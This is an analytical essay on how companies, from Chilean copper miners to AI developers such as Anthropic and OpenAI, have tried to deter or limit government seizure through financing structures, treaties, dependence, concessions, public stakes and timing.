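A company that can't move its property out of a government's reach can still try to make seizing it less worthwhile for the government. Foreign mining and oil companies have the longest record of doing this, because they often worked in countries whose courts gave them little protection.

### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described multinationals' basic problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company builds a mine, the government needs its money and expertise, and the company can still go elsewhere, so it gets good terms. Once it has built the mine, it can't move the shafts and smelters. Everyone now knows the ore is there and local engineers learn to run the site, so the government can demand more tax, or the whole mine, at much less risk. *From the Obsolescing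 Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the company's assets as turning into "hostages".

Vernon did not think the decline was inevitable. If an industry's technology keeps getting harder to master, the company still has something the government can't supply, as happened when oil production moved into deep water. A company can also hold back part of what it contributes, because a government still waiting for most of its revenue has a reason to leave the company in place. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez studied major oil companies' assets that began production between 1974 and 1999. They found that investment, production and tax payments came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones.

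### Kennecott's partners on three continents

Two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, ran Chile's largest copper mines in the 1960s. The political scientist Theodore Moran interviewed senior managers at both for *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973). Robert Haldeman, Kennecott's head of Chilean operations, had thought since the mid-1950s that Chile would eventually nationalize El Teniente, Kennecott's mine. The mine needed a large investment to keep its output from falling, and Kennecott decided to make it only with money from outside the company.

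Its chance came in 1964, when Eduardo Frei called for "Chileanization", or part-ownership of the mines by the state. To the surprise of Frei's negotiators, Kennecott offered to sell a majority. A blog account by Simpson (2011), in *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses*, which agrees with Moran's figures where the two overlap, gives the terms:

- **Chile** bought 51% of the mine for $80 million, which Kennecott lent to the new joint venture. Kennecott kept a contract to manage the mine for at least ten years, and its tax rate fell from over 80% to 44%.
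- **The US government** lent the venture $110 million through the Export-Import Bank. Another agency insured Kennecott's $80 million, plus interest, against expropriation.
- **Foreign customers and banks** came in through long-term sales contracts. Kennecott sold the right to collect on these contracts to European banks for $30 million and to Japanese institutions for $15 million.

Chile also guaranteed the loans from Kennecott and the Export-Import Bank under New York law. Haldeman said the aim was to ensure that "nobody expropriates Kennecott without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

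Political risk insurance compensates an investor if a government takes its property, and the insurer normally takes over the investor's claim against that government. If Chile had seized Kennecott's property, Washington would therefore have had its own financial dispute with Chile. The insured sum was larger than the $69 million book value of Kennecott's whole Chilean business before the deal. As part of the agreement, Chile accepted a new valuation of $286 million, so Kennecott's remaining 49% was worth about $140 million on paper.

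Anaconda did much less to spread the risk, although it had far more to lose. It invested its own capital and tried to persuade Chilean politicians that treating it well would bring the country more copper. It kept majority ownership of its two main mines until 1969, when Frei's government pressed it to sell 51%.

| | Kennecott | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's share of the company's copper output, mid-1960s | about 30% | 51% |
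| Chile's share of its earnings | 13% | 67% |
| Gross investment in Chile, 1945–65 | $53 million | $347 million |

### What the companies recovered

Kennecott's arrangements did not stop the seizure. In July 1971, under President Salvador Allende, Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalize the large copper mines. Chile then deducted $774 million in past "excess profits" from the compensation it owed, which left nothing for Kennecott's or Anaconda's shares in their main mines.

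Moran found that Kennecott had misjudged Chilean politics. While it was building its alliances, many people in Santiago expected the next president to be a Christian Democrat or a conservative, whom some extra foreign pressure might sway. By the 1970 election, nationalization had such wide support that even the Christian Democratic candidate backed it. Allende had a very large alliance of his own, made up of people who expected to gain from expropriation. Decker and Bucheli argue that a government needs such an alliance to expropriate.

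Kennecott's foreign customers did not help it much either. Chile mined about 712,000 tonnes of copper in 1971, well short of what the companies had planned but 13% more than in their best year. Buyers could still get the copper at the world price, so they had little reason to care who ran the mine.

Kennecott did much better at recovering its money. Allende promised to honour the foreign loans for the mines' expansion, which came to more than $350 million. The CIA expected that, to protect Chile's credit rating, he would have to pay more for the mines than he had probably intended. Moran calculated that Kennecott left with at least $93 million, its guaranteed $80 million plus interest. It had also received about $115 million in profits between 1964 and 1970, and it still claimed another $178 million for its shares.

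Anaconda's insurer, by then called the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC), refused to pay. Anaconda had bought "standby" cover, a cheaper option that let it switch on full protection later, and had applied it to money it had already invested. According to the arbitration record, *Anaconda Company and Chile Copper Company-Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1975), OPIC said it had not intended standby cover to work that way, but did not claim that Anaconda had acted improperly. Anaconda won on liability, with the amount left for later negotiation. OPIC rewrote its contracts to prevent other investors from using standby cover this way.

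Both companies received more after the military overthrew Allende in September 1973. The junta reopened talks within weeks, as Time's *NATIONALIZATION* reported. In 1974 it agreed to pay Anaconda about $253 million and Kennecott about $68 million for its shares, mostly in notes payable over several years. Anaconda received the larger sum because it had lost much more. Because these settlements followed a coup, they are weak evidence that either company's tactics worked.

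The $93 million is better evidence, because Allende's government had accepted that debt while refusing to pay for the shares. Kennecott had turned part of its ownership into a loan that Chile could not easily repudiate. It also benefited from having put less of its own money at risk.

### Which companies governments seized

Chile acted near the height of a worldwide wave. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 1979, treating each government action as one event even if it covered several firms. The yearly number peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell to 17 in 1979. Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992 and found only 16 more. Kobrin argued that expropriations declined partly because governments had become better at controlling foreign firms through taxes and regulation, and no longer needed to own them. Decker and Bucheli identify a later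 wave in the early 2000s.

David Bradley's *Managing Against Expropriation* (1977) found that governments seized large American subsidiaries far more often than small ones, and joint ventures with the host state far more often than wholly owned companies. They rarely took companies that depended on advanced technology. Governments tend to demand stakes in the industries they most want to control, so the high rate of seizure among joint ventures could reflect the industries involved, with the stake itself making little difference. The result therefore may not count against Kennecott's decision to sell a majority stake to Chile.

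*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011), which covered the industry worldwide from 1960 to 2006, found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. This held even when the researchers compared each country only with itself at other times. An earlier version of the paper, summarised on VoxEU, counted 73 nationalizations up to 2002.

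It is not obvious why a government would take an oil company when prices rise, since it could raise taxes and keep an efficient operator. The difficulty is that nobody can make the government keep a promise to stop at taxes. Only its interest in future revenue protects the company. In a simplified version of the argument, a government seizes the company when:

G > (a − b) / r

G is the extra money the government gets immediately by seizing the business. The government's yearly benefit is a if the company keeps running the business and b if the state runs it. The discount rate, r, measures how much less the government values money next year than money now. If a is $4 billion more than b and r is 10%, the government gives up future benefits worth $40 billion today, so it gains from seizure only if G is larger than that. A government worried about surviving the next election might have an r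 of 25%, and then G would only have to exceed $16 billion. A jump in the oil price raises G at once, but may barely change a and b if the government expects prices to fall again.

Most of the nationalizations happened in the 1970s, when oil prices were high and a political movement in oil-producing countries sought to take back their resources. The study controls for the long-run trend in prices, but it can't fully separate the effect of high prices from the effect of that decade's politics.

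**Suppliers and customers.** A company may also be safer if seizing it would hurt other firms in the country. Johns and Wellhausen (2016), in *Under One Roof*, argue that such firms will lobby to protect it, especially if it buys a lot from them. They also expect weaker protection when the same amount of business is spread over many partners, because each will be tempted to leave the lobbying to others.

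Their international data cover 94 arbitration claims that American companies filed against 38 governments between 2002 and 2012. Countries with closer supply-chain ties to the United States faced fewer claims relative to American investment. The relationship was weak. It was statistically significant in three of four models, but only at the 10% level, and the models explained at most 3% of the variation.

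They also surveyed government-relations executives at American companies in Russia. Of 703 people contacted, 56 replied. Executives whose firms bought some of their supplies from Russian companies, but less than a quarter, rated their worry about government interference 1.4 to 1.8 points higher on a four-point scale than those whose firms bought at least three-quarters. But the more worried group included only seven firms, and the eight firms that reported no Russian suppliers were among the least worried. The survey measured concern about seizure, so it can't establish that using local suppliers prevented any seizures.

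In Azerbaijan, BP bought from many local firms, and executives there told Johns and Wellhausen that these suppliers gave it informal protection. Barmek, a Turkish company that won a contract in 2001 to run Baku's electricity grid, relied instead on friendships with officials. After police arrested its main ally in the government in 2005, prosecutors brought 30 criminal cases against Barmek employees, and the state forced a change of ownership. Barmek's only local suppliers were power plants, which could sell their electricity to whoever ran the grid. BP also had joint ventures with the state oil company, so its suppliers may not have been its only protection.

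### Treaty protection and its timing

Thousands of investment treaties also protect foreign companies by letting them sue a host state for money before an international tribunal (Moehlecke and Wellhausen, *Political Risk and International Investment Law*, 2022). A company whose own country has no treaty with the host state can own its investment through a subsidiary in a country that does. Whether a tribunal accepts this arrangement depends largely on when the company set it up.

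The United States had no investment treaty with Venezuela, so in 2005 and 2006 ExxonMobil placed a Dutch holding company above its Venezuelan oil projects, which brought them under a treaty between the Netherlands and Venezuela. Venezuela raised the royalties and taxes on these projects before nationalizing them in 2007. In 2010, the tribunal in *Mobil v. Venezuela* ruled that a company could legitimately restructure to gain treaty protection for future disputes. It agreed to hear the nationalization claim, but not the royalty and tax claims to the extent that those disputes had begun before the restructuring.

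Winning the right to sue did not guarantee ExxonMobil compensation. The tribunal awarded it about $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review committee annulled most of that in 2017. A new tribunal added only about $77 million in 2023, after subtracting what the company had already recovered from Venezuela's state oil company in a separate case.

Philip Morris restructured too late to gain treaty protection. The Australian government announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packaging for cigarettes. In February 2011, Philip Morris's Hong Kong company bought the group's Australian business, then sued under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Australia* rejected the case in 2015 without deciding whether plain packaging had broken the treaty. It held that restructuring to gain treaty protection was an abuse once there was a reasonable prospect of the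 specific dispute, and this dispute had been foreseeable since the government's announcement ten months before the purchase.

A published trigger could bring that date forward. If a law allowed a takeover at 10^26 training operations, an investor in a developer planning a larger run could foresee the dispute as soon as the law passed, and possibly when the government announced the bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would only have officials develop options that include nationalization, probably makes a specific takeover less foreseeable than such a law would. Investors who wanted treaty protection would be safest arranging it before any such proposal existed.

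### How far these methods would protect an AI developer

**Treaties and insurance** offer little protection to a developer facing its own government. A domestic company generally can't bring a treaty claim against its own state, but in *Tokios Tokelés v. Ukraine* (2004), a tribunal let a Lithuanian company sue Ukraine even though Ukrainians owned 99% of it. Other tribunals have based their decisions on who really owned the company, and newer treaties often let a state deny protection to shell companies.

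A developer's foreign investors may have their own claim, depending on where they are based. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, has invested in Anthropic, and the US–Singapore free trade agreement allows Singaporean investors to sue the US government. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, is Japanese, and the United States has no treaty with Japan that gives SoftBank the same right. Many American treaties also exempt measures that the government considers necessary for its essential security, and the government would surely invoke that exemption if it took over an AI laboratory. Even if an investor won, it would receive money only for its own loss, and the developer would not get its models back.

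Public political risk insurers mostly cover investments abroad, so they would not help an American developer against the US government either. Both protections do suit a data centre that an American company builds in another country, where the host government might seize it.

**Foreign and domestic creditors** would have some influence, since AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily to build data centres. Chile needed foreign credit, which Kennecott's lenders could threaten to withhold, but the United States and China are much less exposed to that threat. Either could also honour the loans but refuse to pay for the shares, as Allende promised to do, and the lenders would then have no reason to resist. A developer's owners would gain more from Kennecott's other tactic of financing growth with outside money and keeping less of their own at risk.

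Suppliers might be no more reliable as allies. Frontier developers buy so much computing power that, on Johns and Wellhausen's theory, chipmakers and cloud companies should have a strong reason to defend them. But a state-run laboratory would need chips too. Unless suppliers expected the government to buy less or pay late, they would have little reason to defend the developers, like Baku's power plants.

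Data centres fit Vernon's model almost exactly. A developer spends billions of dollars on a site and then cannot move the buildings or their power connections. Owning sites in several countries would prevent any one government from physically seizing them all, though the home government could still give orders to the parent company.

Model weights are easy to move, and any copy the state seized would lose value quickly as competitors released better models. A seized frontier model may give the state only a year or so of advantage unless it can train the model's successor, whereas a seized copper mine produces for decades.

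That makes skilled staff the closest equivalent to the advanced technology that protected some of the companies Bradley studied. If researchers refused to work for the state, b in the inequality above would fall and seizure would become less attractive. Employees whom other companies want to hire can credibly threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did effectively in November 2023. The threat would be weaker if the government took over several laboratories at once or offered to match the researchers' pay. Some researchers might also agree with the takeover.

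The protection could disappear just when the developer most needed it. A model that could do most of the work of building its successor would reduce the state's need for the staff, just as trained Chilean engineers reduced the need for Kennecott, so the government would have less to lose by running the company badly. The model would also raise G sharply, like a jump in the oil price, giving the government more to gain from seizing the company.

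## Becoming indispensable to government or giving it a stake

A firm can also protect itself by making the government depend on it. If officials can't get the same service elsewhere, punishing the firm would damage the state's own operations. But dependence gives officials a reason to take control, because an irreplaceable supplier could withdraw the service or forbid some uses of it. Some firms instead offer the government something in advance, such as outside audits or a block of shares, in the hope that it won't demand more.

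### When dependence protects a firm

A government in a dispute with a supplier can accept the supplier's terms, switch to another supplier or take control. Suppose these options would cost it A, S and C respectively, and it picks the cheapest. The cost of switching is roughly:

S = v × t + q

Here v is the value of the service lost each month during the switch, t is the number of months the switch takes, and q is the lasting loss if the replacement is worse.

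Suppose accepting the firm's terms would cost the government $10 billion, taking control would cost $30 billion, and the service is worth $1 billion a month. If an equally good replacement takes three months to install, switching costs $3 billion in lost service and the firm loses its contract. If it takes 24 months, switching costs $24 billion and the government accepts the firm's terms. But if officials could run the service without the firm's staff, taking control might cost only $6 billion, and they would take control instead.

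The number of substitutes and the time needed to switch therefore determine only whether the government can drop the firm. If it can't, the firm's safety depends on how badly officials want to change its terms and how well they could manage without its staff. Officials can also accept the terms for now while they build up a second supplier, so S tends to fall over time.

### SpaceX in 2025

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, held about $22 billion in federal contracts when Musk fell out with President Trump in June 2025. Trump threatened to end the contracts, and Musk threatened to decommission Dragon, the only American spacecraft then able to carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station. Musk soon backed down. The White House told the Defense Department and NASA to examine the contracts so that the government could retaliate quickly if Trump decided to, four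 people familiar with the order told Reuters.

On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, asked agencies for a "scorecard" on each SpaceX contract. It covered the contract's value and whether any competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most contracts were critical to defence or to NASA. SpaceX had carried out 83% of the world's satellite launches the year before, and the government had cancelled none of its contracts when The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Just Can’t Quit Elon Musk’s SpaceX* appeared in July.

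This account relies on unnamed officials, and the government's dependence on SpaceX may not have been its only reason for leaving the company alone. Musk had retracted some of his criticism, and it was unclear whether the government could legally cancel the contracts. Still, officials asked specifically about competitors, so the lack of alternatives probably mattered a good deal.

The protection was weaker for future work. Reuters reported that Pentagon officials considered giving SpaceX a smaller part in a planned missile-defence system. Other countries were already looking for alternatives to SpaceX's satellites because they found Musk unpredictable, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025).

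Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, saw the government's dependence on SpaceX as a reason for state control. After Musk threatened to retire Dragon, Bannon urged Trump to seize the company under the Defense Production Act, The Independent reported. The scorecards dealt with cancelling contracts, so they don't show how seriously officials took this idea. But a firm that threatens to withdraw an irreplaceable service probably weakens its own protection, because the threat makes it look more dangerous for the government to leave the firm alone.

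### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, MeriTalk reported. Of their models, only Anthropic's Claude was on the military's classified systems, where it ran through the software company Palantir. The military used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

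Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow every lawful use and said it could not negotiate individual cases with a supplier. The other three companies had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

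Officials knew how much they relied on Claude. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), one said that any break would require "an orderly replacement". Nine days later, another said, "we need them and we need them now".

The second remark appeared in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), which described the ultimatum Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth delivered on 24 February. If Anthropic did not back down, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk, barring its products from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt Claude to the military's needs.

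Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. The threats are hard to reconcile as legal findings, but they are more consistent as responses to the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. The Pentagon could either stop needing Anthropic or take control of what it needed, and Hegseth presented the threats as alternatives.

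The government chose to end its reliance on Anthropic. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. Courts have since upheld one of the Pentagon's two designations and struck down the other.

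The Pentagon did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. Compulsion would probably have worked badly, because changing Claude's behavior would have required Anthropic's engineers to cooperate. The Pentagon also had other companies to turn to.

**The removal of Claude** took about seven months. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explained that staff had to remove each integration separately, and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system.

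By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That included all the work on Maven, Palantir's system for organising intelligence data. On 5 October, more than five weeks after Trump's six-month period had ended, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (cited in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

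Michael said that Maven users much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted, so he had reason to present the switch as a success. Pentagon staff used advanced Anthropic models, including Mythos, throughout the dispute, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*.

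The Pentagon's dependence on Claude slowed Anthropic's removal but did not prevent it. The company made the switch easier by promising to supply its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took. Threatening to withdraw Claude during the fighting in Iran would have given the company more leverage for a few weeks, but it would also have given the Pentagon a much stronger reason to compel it.

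Anthropic fared worse than SpaceX mainly because it was easier to replace. Nobody else had enough rockets to take over SpaceX's launches, and building more would take years. The Pentagon already had contracts with three of Anthropic's rivals, and they accepted terms that Anthropic would not.

Cancelling the contract would also have given the Pentagon little financial leverage over Anthropic, because the contract's $200 million ceiling was about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue the company reported that February. This may be one reason officials chose a penalty that also affected Anthropic's other customers.

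Michael later called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. A government that agrees will keep several suppliers ready, which will make it hard for an AI developer to stay indispensable for long.

Civilian agencies deepened their dependence on Claude. In October the Department of Health and Human Services said it planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition because only Claude could meet its needs. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, thought this amounted to admitting dependence, and doubted that such general chatbot services required a single supplier. On 27 October Anthropic also announced a 40% discount for federal, state and local bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government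 AI deal*. Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance barely affected a health department's work, so the department had little reason to pay for a switch.

A developer that crossed a state-control trigger might be in a very different position from Anthropic in 2026. If its best model were a year or two ahead of every competitor, the government could not replace it in seven months. Officials would also care much more about the terms on which they could use it, so A would rise with S. The developer's protection would then depend mostly on C, and therefore on whether its researchers would work for the state.

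Some industry leaders expect the combination of dependence and resentment to lead to state ownership. During the Pentagon dispute, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that companies that threatened white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military would lead to nationalization, Futurism reported. Karp has a commercial interest in this warning because Palantir sells software to the military. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it might be better for the government to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of work, but he thought this was unlikely on the current path.

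### Conceding enough to avoid a law

Firms can also make concessions before the government demands them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) sets out an economic theory of when this works, using pollution as its example. Firms first decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether organising to get a law is worth the effort. If they do organise, citizens and firms compete to influence what the law requires. Firms can avoid that contest by reducing pollution just enough that citizens no longer find it worthwhile to organise.

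In simplified form, citizens do not press for a law when:

B − b ≤ K

B is the benefit citizens would expect from a law, b is the benefit they already get from the firms' voluntary action, and K is the cost of organising and lobbying. If a law would be worth $100 million to citizens and cost them $30 million to obtain, the firms need to provide $70 million of benefit voluntarily. If organising became easier and K fell to $10 million, the firms would have to provide $90 million. If K were above $100 million, the firms could safely do nothing.

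Citizens in this example are no worse off than they would be with a law, because they save what they would have spent fighting for it. Maxwell and his co-authors identify conditions under which both sides gain.

They tested the theory with figures on toxic chemical releases in American states between 1988 and 1992. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, since people can organise more easily where groups already exist. Releases fell faster in states with more members, as the theory predicts. But people in those states may also have put pressure on firms in other ways, such as through local campaigns or what they bought. They also tested only whether a stronger threat leads firms to pollute less, so the results don't show that the reductions prevented any laws.

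**The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 resembles a concession of this kind. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

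The accord commits the companies to far less than the FRONTIER Act would require, and by December it had not ended the effort in Congress to pass a version of that bill.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for federal laws in June, so avoiding legislation can't be the whole explanation for the accord either. They may have wanted to influence the law more than to prevent it, and the accord gives them an example of light regulation to cite.

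The theory fits Congress better than it fits the president. Passing a law is slow and politically difficult, so K is high and a modest concession might be enough. A president who already has the necessary powers can act in days, so K is low and the firm would have to concede almost everything he wanted. Anthropic offered the Pentagon every lawful use of Claude except two, and the Pentagon still rejected the offer.

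A concession also has to be believable. Voluntary audits reduce the demand for a law only while people expect the companies to continue them. Companies can abandon voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development.

### Offering the government shares

Giving the government a share of the company is a larger concession than agreeing to an audit. On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government a 5% stake. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5pc stake FT reports*). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who described the conversations as very preliminary. The two sides probably discussed a stake, but none of these reports describes an agreement.

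The 5% stake OpenAI proposed giving the US government would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Altman reportedly suggested that the other leading American developers give up the same share, and that a fund hold all the stakes for the public. He first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025.

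Public distrust was part of the reason for the talks. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* cites a poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Senator Bernie Sanders called in June for the government to take a 50% stake in the big AI companies, Reuters reported. He wanted to put the shares in a public fund, which he expected to give the public a say in how the technology develops. Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics.

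| | OpenAI's reported proposal | Sanders's proposal | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's share | 5% | 50% of each large AI company | About 10% |
| How it gets the shares | Gift from the company | New law | $8.9 billion in awards already promised to Intel |
| Influence over the company | Not reported | A public role in decisions | No board seat |
| Status when last reported | Preliminary talks, July 2026 | Planned bill, June 2026 | Agreed August 2025 |

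The Intel agreement is the only one of the three whose terms are known. According to Intel's August 2025 announcement, the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its chip-making business falls below 51%. The investment is passive, but a sale of Intel's factories would trigger the state's right to increase its stake.

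OpenAI could not simply copy the Intel deal. The government paid for its Intel shares with money it had already awarded, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. A stake in AI laboratories would probably need a new act of Congress, according to Axios.

### What a stake would change

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a small public stake could become "political insurance" for an AI company. Giving up some equity might cost the owners less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. The stake would also let the company argue that citizens share in its profits.

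The price of this insurance is easy to calculate. Suppose the owners expect to lose a share L of the company's value to state control, and giving away 5% would lower that expected loss to M. The gift pays off when:

0.95 × (1 − M) > 1 − L

The stake has to bring the expected loss below about 26.3% if L is 30%, but only below 80% if L is 81%. Owners who think they will probably lose most of the company therefore risk little by offering a stake, even if they doubt it will help much.

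Intel's experience offers some support for the insurance argument. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive resign. The chief executive kept his job, and Trump became enthusiastic about the government's stake. But Trump might have relented anyway, because he had softened after meeting the chief executive, before the deal was agreed, and Intel makes chips that the government wants produced in America.

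A stake gives the government a financial reason not to damage the company. Axios noted that a government with shares in OpenAI would have an interest in whether officials limited the release of a model. A 5% stake would provide only a weak incentive. If an order to withhold a model cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by a fifth, the government would lose about $8.5 billion on its shares, which is a small sum for the United States and would hardly deter officials who feared a catastrophe. With a 50% stake, the loss would be about $85 billion.

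The same shares would make a full takeover cheaper. If the government paid the market price, it would need about $809 billion to buy the remaining 95% of OpenAI, but only $426 billion if it already held half. A takeover would also not necessarily reduce the value of the government's existing shares, if the company kept working well. A stake therefore protects a company better against rules that would hurt its business than against a takeover.

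A government that owns part of a company may also come to want more of it. Trump said in May that he "should have asked for more" of Intel, whose value had increased about fivefold since the deal. Chile bought 51% of Kennecott's mine, then took the rest a few years later. Neither case proves that the first stake caused the demand for more. Any investor might want more of a company whose share price had risen like Intel's, and nationalization had broad support in Chile by 1970. But a partial stake gives officials experience as owners and gives the public a reason to see the company as already partly theirs.

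The control that comes with a stake depends more on its terms than its size. If the government took a stake in OpenAI, the foundation would still appoint the directors unless Congress changed that arrangement.

Kalash recommends that any public stake have capped or suspended voting rights and be held by a fund separate from the regulators. He also recommends that companies get no immunity from antitrust or safety law in return for shares. These conditions would make it harder for the government to turn a stake into control, but they would also remove much of the benefit companies might hope for. If the fund could not influence regulators and the regulators ignored the fund's profits, OpenAI would have given away $42.6 billion mainly for public goodwill.

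## Racing to grow before the trigger takes effect

A firm can use contracts, audits and gifts of shares to try to influence how a government uses its power over the firm. The firm can also try to earn, build or release as much as possible before the government has that power.

### How a future rule can speed up the activity it targets

The economist Ngo Van Long worked out the basic theory in a 1975 article on natural resources and the risk of nationalization. A company that owns an oil field can sell a barrel today or leave it in the ground for later. If the government might seize the field without paying, the company may never sell the barrels it leaves, so it pumps faster. A steady yearly risk of losing everything works like a higher interest rate.

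Suppose one company supplies the whole market, pumping costs nothing, and a 1% rise in the oil price always cuts demand by ε%. The company then sells its remaining oil at a yearly rate of:

ε × (r + h)

r is the interest rate and h is the yearly risk of a takeover. If ε is 2, r is 4% and there is no takeover risk, the company sells its remaining oil at 8% a year, and half is gone in just under nine years. A takeover risk of 10% a year raises the rate to 28%, and half the oil is gone in two and a half years.

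Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, applied similar reasoning to climate policy. If owners of coal, oil and gas expect gradually stricter policies to push down future prices, they will extract more now, and a policy intended to cut emissions could raise them for a while. Economists call this the green paradox. The effect depends on the burden growing over time, because owners gain nothing by selling early if they expect to lose as much today as later. There is far more theory than evidence behind the idea, and Van der Ploeg (2016) complained of too little convincing work on whether the effect is large in practice.

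The threat of seizure also discourages investment. A company that may lose its wells has less reason to drill new ones, so total output could rise or fall. Paltseva and her co-authors found two-year delays in oil investment and production in countries with weak institutions, rather than a rush to produce. The theory works best for assets the firm already has. An AI developer that feared a takeover would have a reason to release a finished model sooner, but also a reason not to start a data centre that needed years to pay for itself.

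### A rushed project and a careful one

Suppose a developer can rush a project and receive 80 after one year, or do it carefully and receive 100 after three years. At a discount rate of 10%, the careful project is worth 100 / 1.1³ = 75.1 today and the rushed one 80 / 1.1 = 72.7, so the developer chooses the careful project. If there is also a yearly risk of about 15% of a takeover in which the owners would lose everything, the effective discount rate rises to 30%. The rushed project is then worth 61.5 and the careful one 45.5.

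These two projects are so close in value that a takeover risk of only 1.6% a year would make the faster one worth more. If the careful project paid 150, it would still be worth more at a discount rate of 30%, by 68.3 to 61.5.

The next table compares a steady yearly risk with triggers that would cost the owners 30% of their later earnings. It assumes that they keep anything they have already received.

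| Threat | Rushed project | Careful project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 75.1 |
| Takeover risk of about 15% a year, total loss | 61.5 | 45.5 |
| Rule that starts in two years, 30% loss | 72.7 | 52.6 |
| Rule that starts in six months, 30% loss | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Rule that starts when the project succeeds, 30% loss | 50.9 | 52.6 |

A fixed start date gives a firm reason to rush only if it can finish before the rule applies. Suppose a developer could finish a project within two years only by rushing, and could not finish it within six months at all. With two years' notice, the developer could avoid the rule by rushing, but with six months' notice the rule would cover the project either way, so there would be no reason to rush. Lawmakers can therefore discourage a race by giving short notice, though that leaves honest firms less time to prepare.

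The last row of the table shows a trigger based on capability. Whichever project the developer chooses, its own success triggers state control, and rushing makes this happen two years earlier. The two-year difference matters more if the developer has other income. Suppose it also earns 50 a year from existing products, and the trigger would cost it 30% of that too. The careful project protects this income for two more years, which increases its lead from 1.7 to about 25.

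Racing towards a capability level can still make sense for a firm that expects to be too entrenched to control once it gets there, perhaps because government contracts have made officials dependent on it. Over the first three years alone, the developer in this example would gain by racing if entrenchment cut its expected loss from 30% to below about 13%. The case for racing is stronger over a longer period, since an entrenched firm would presumably stay hard to control for some time.

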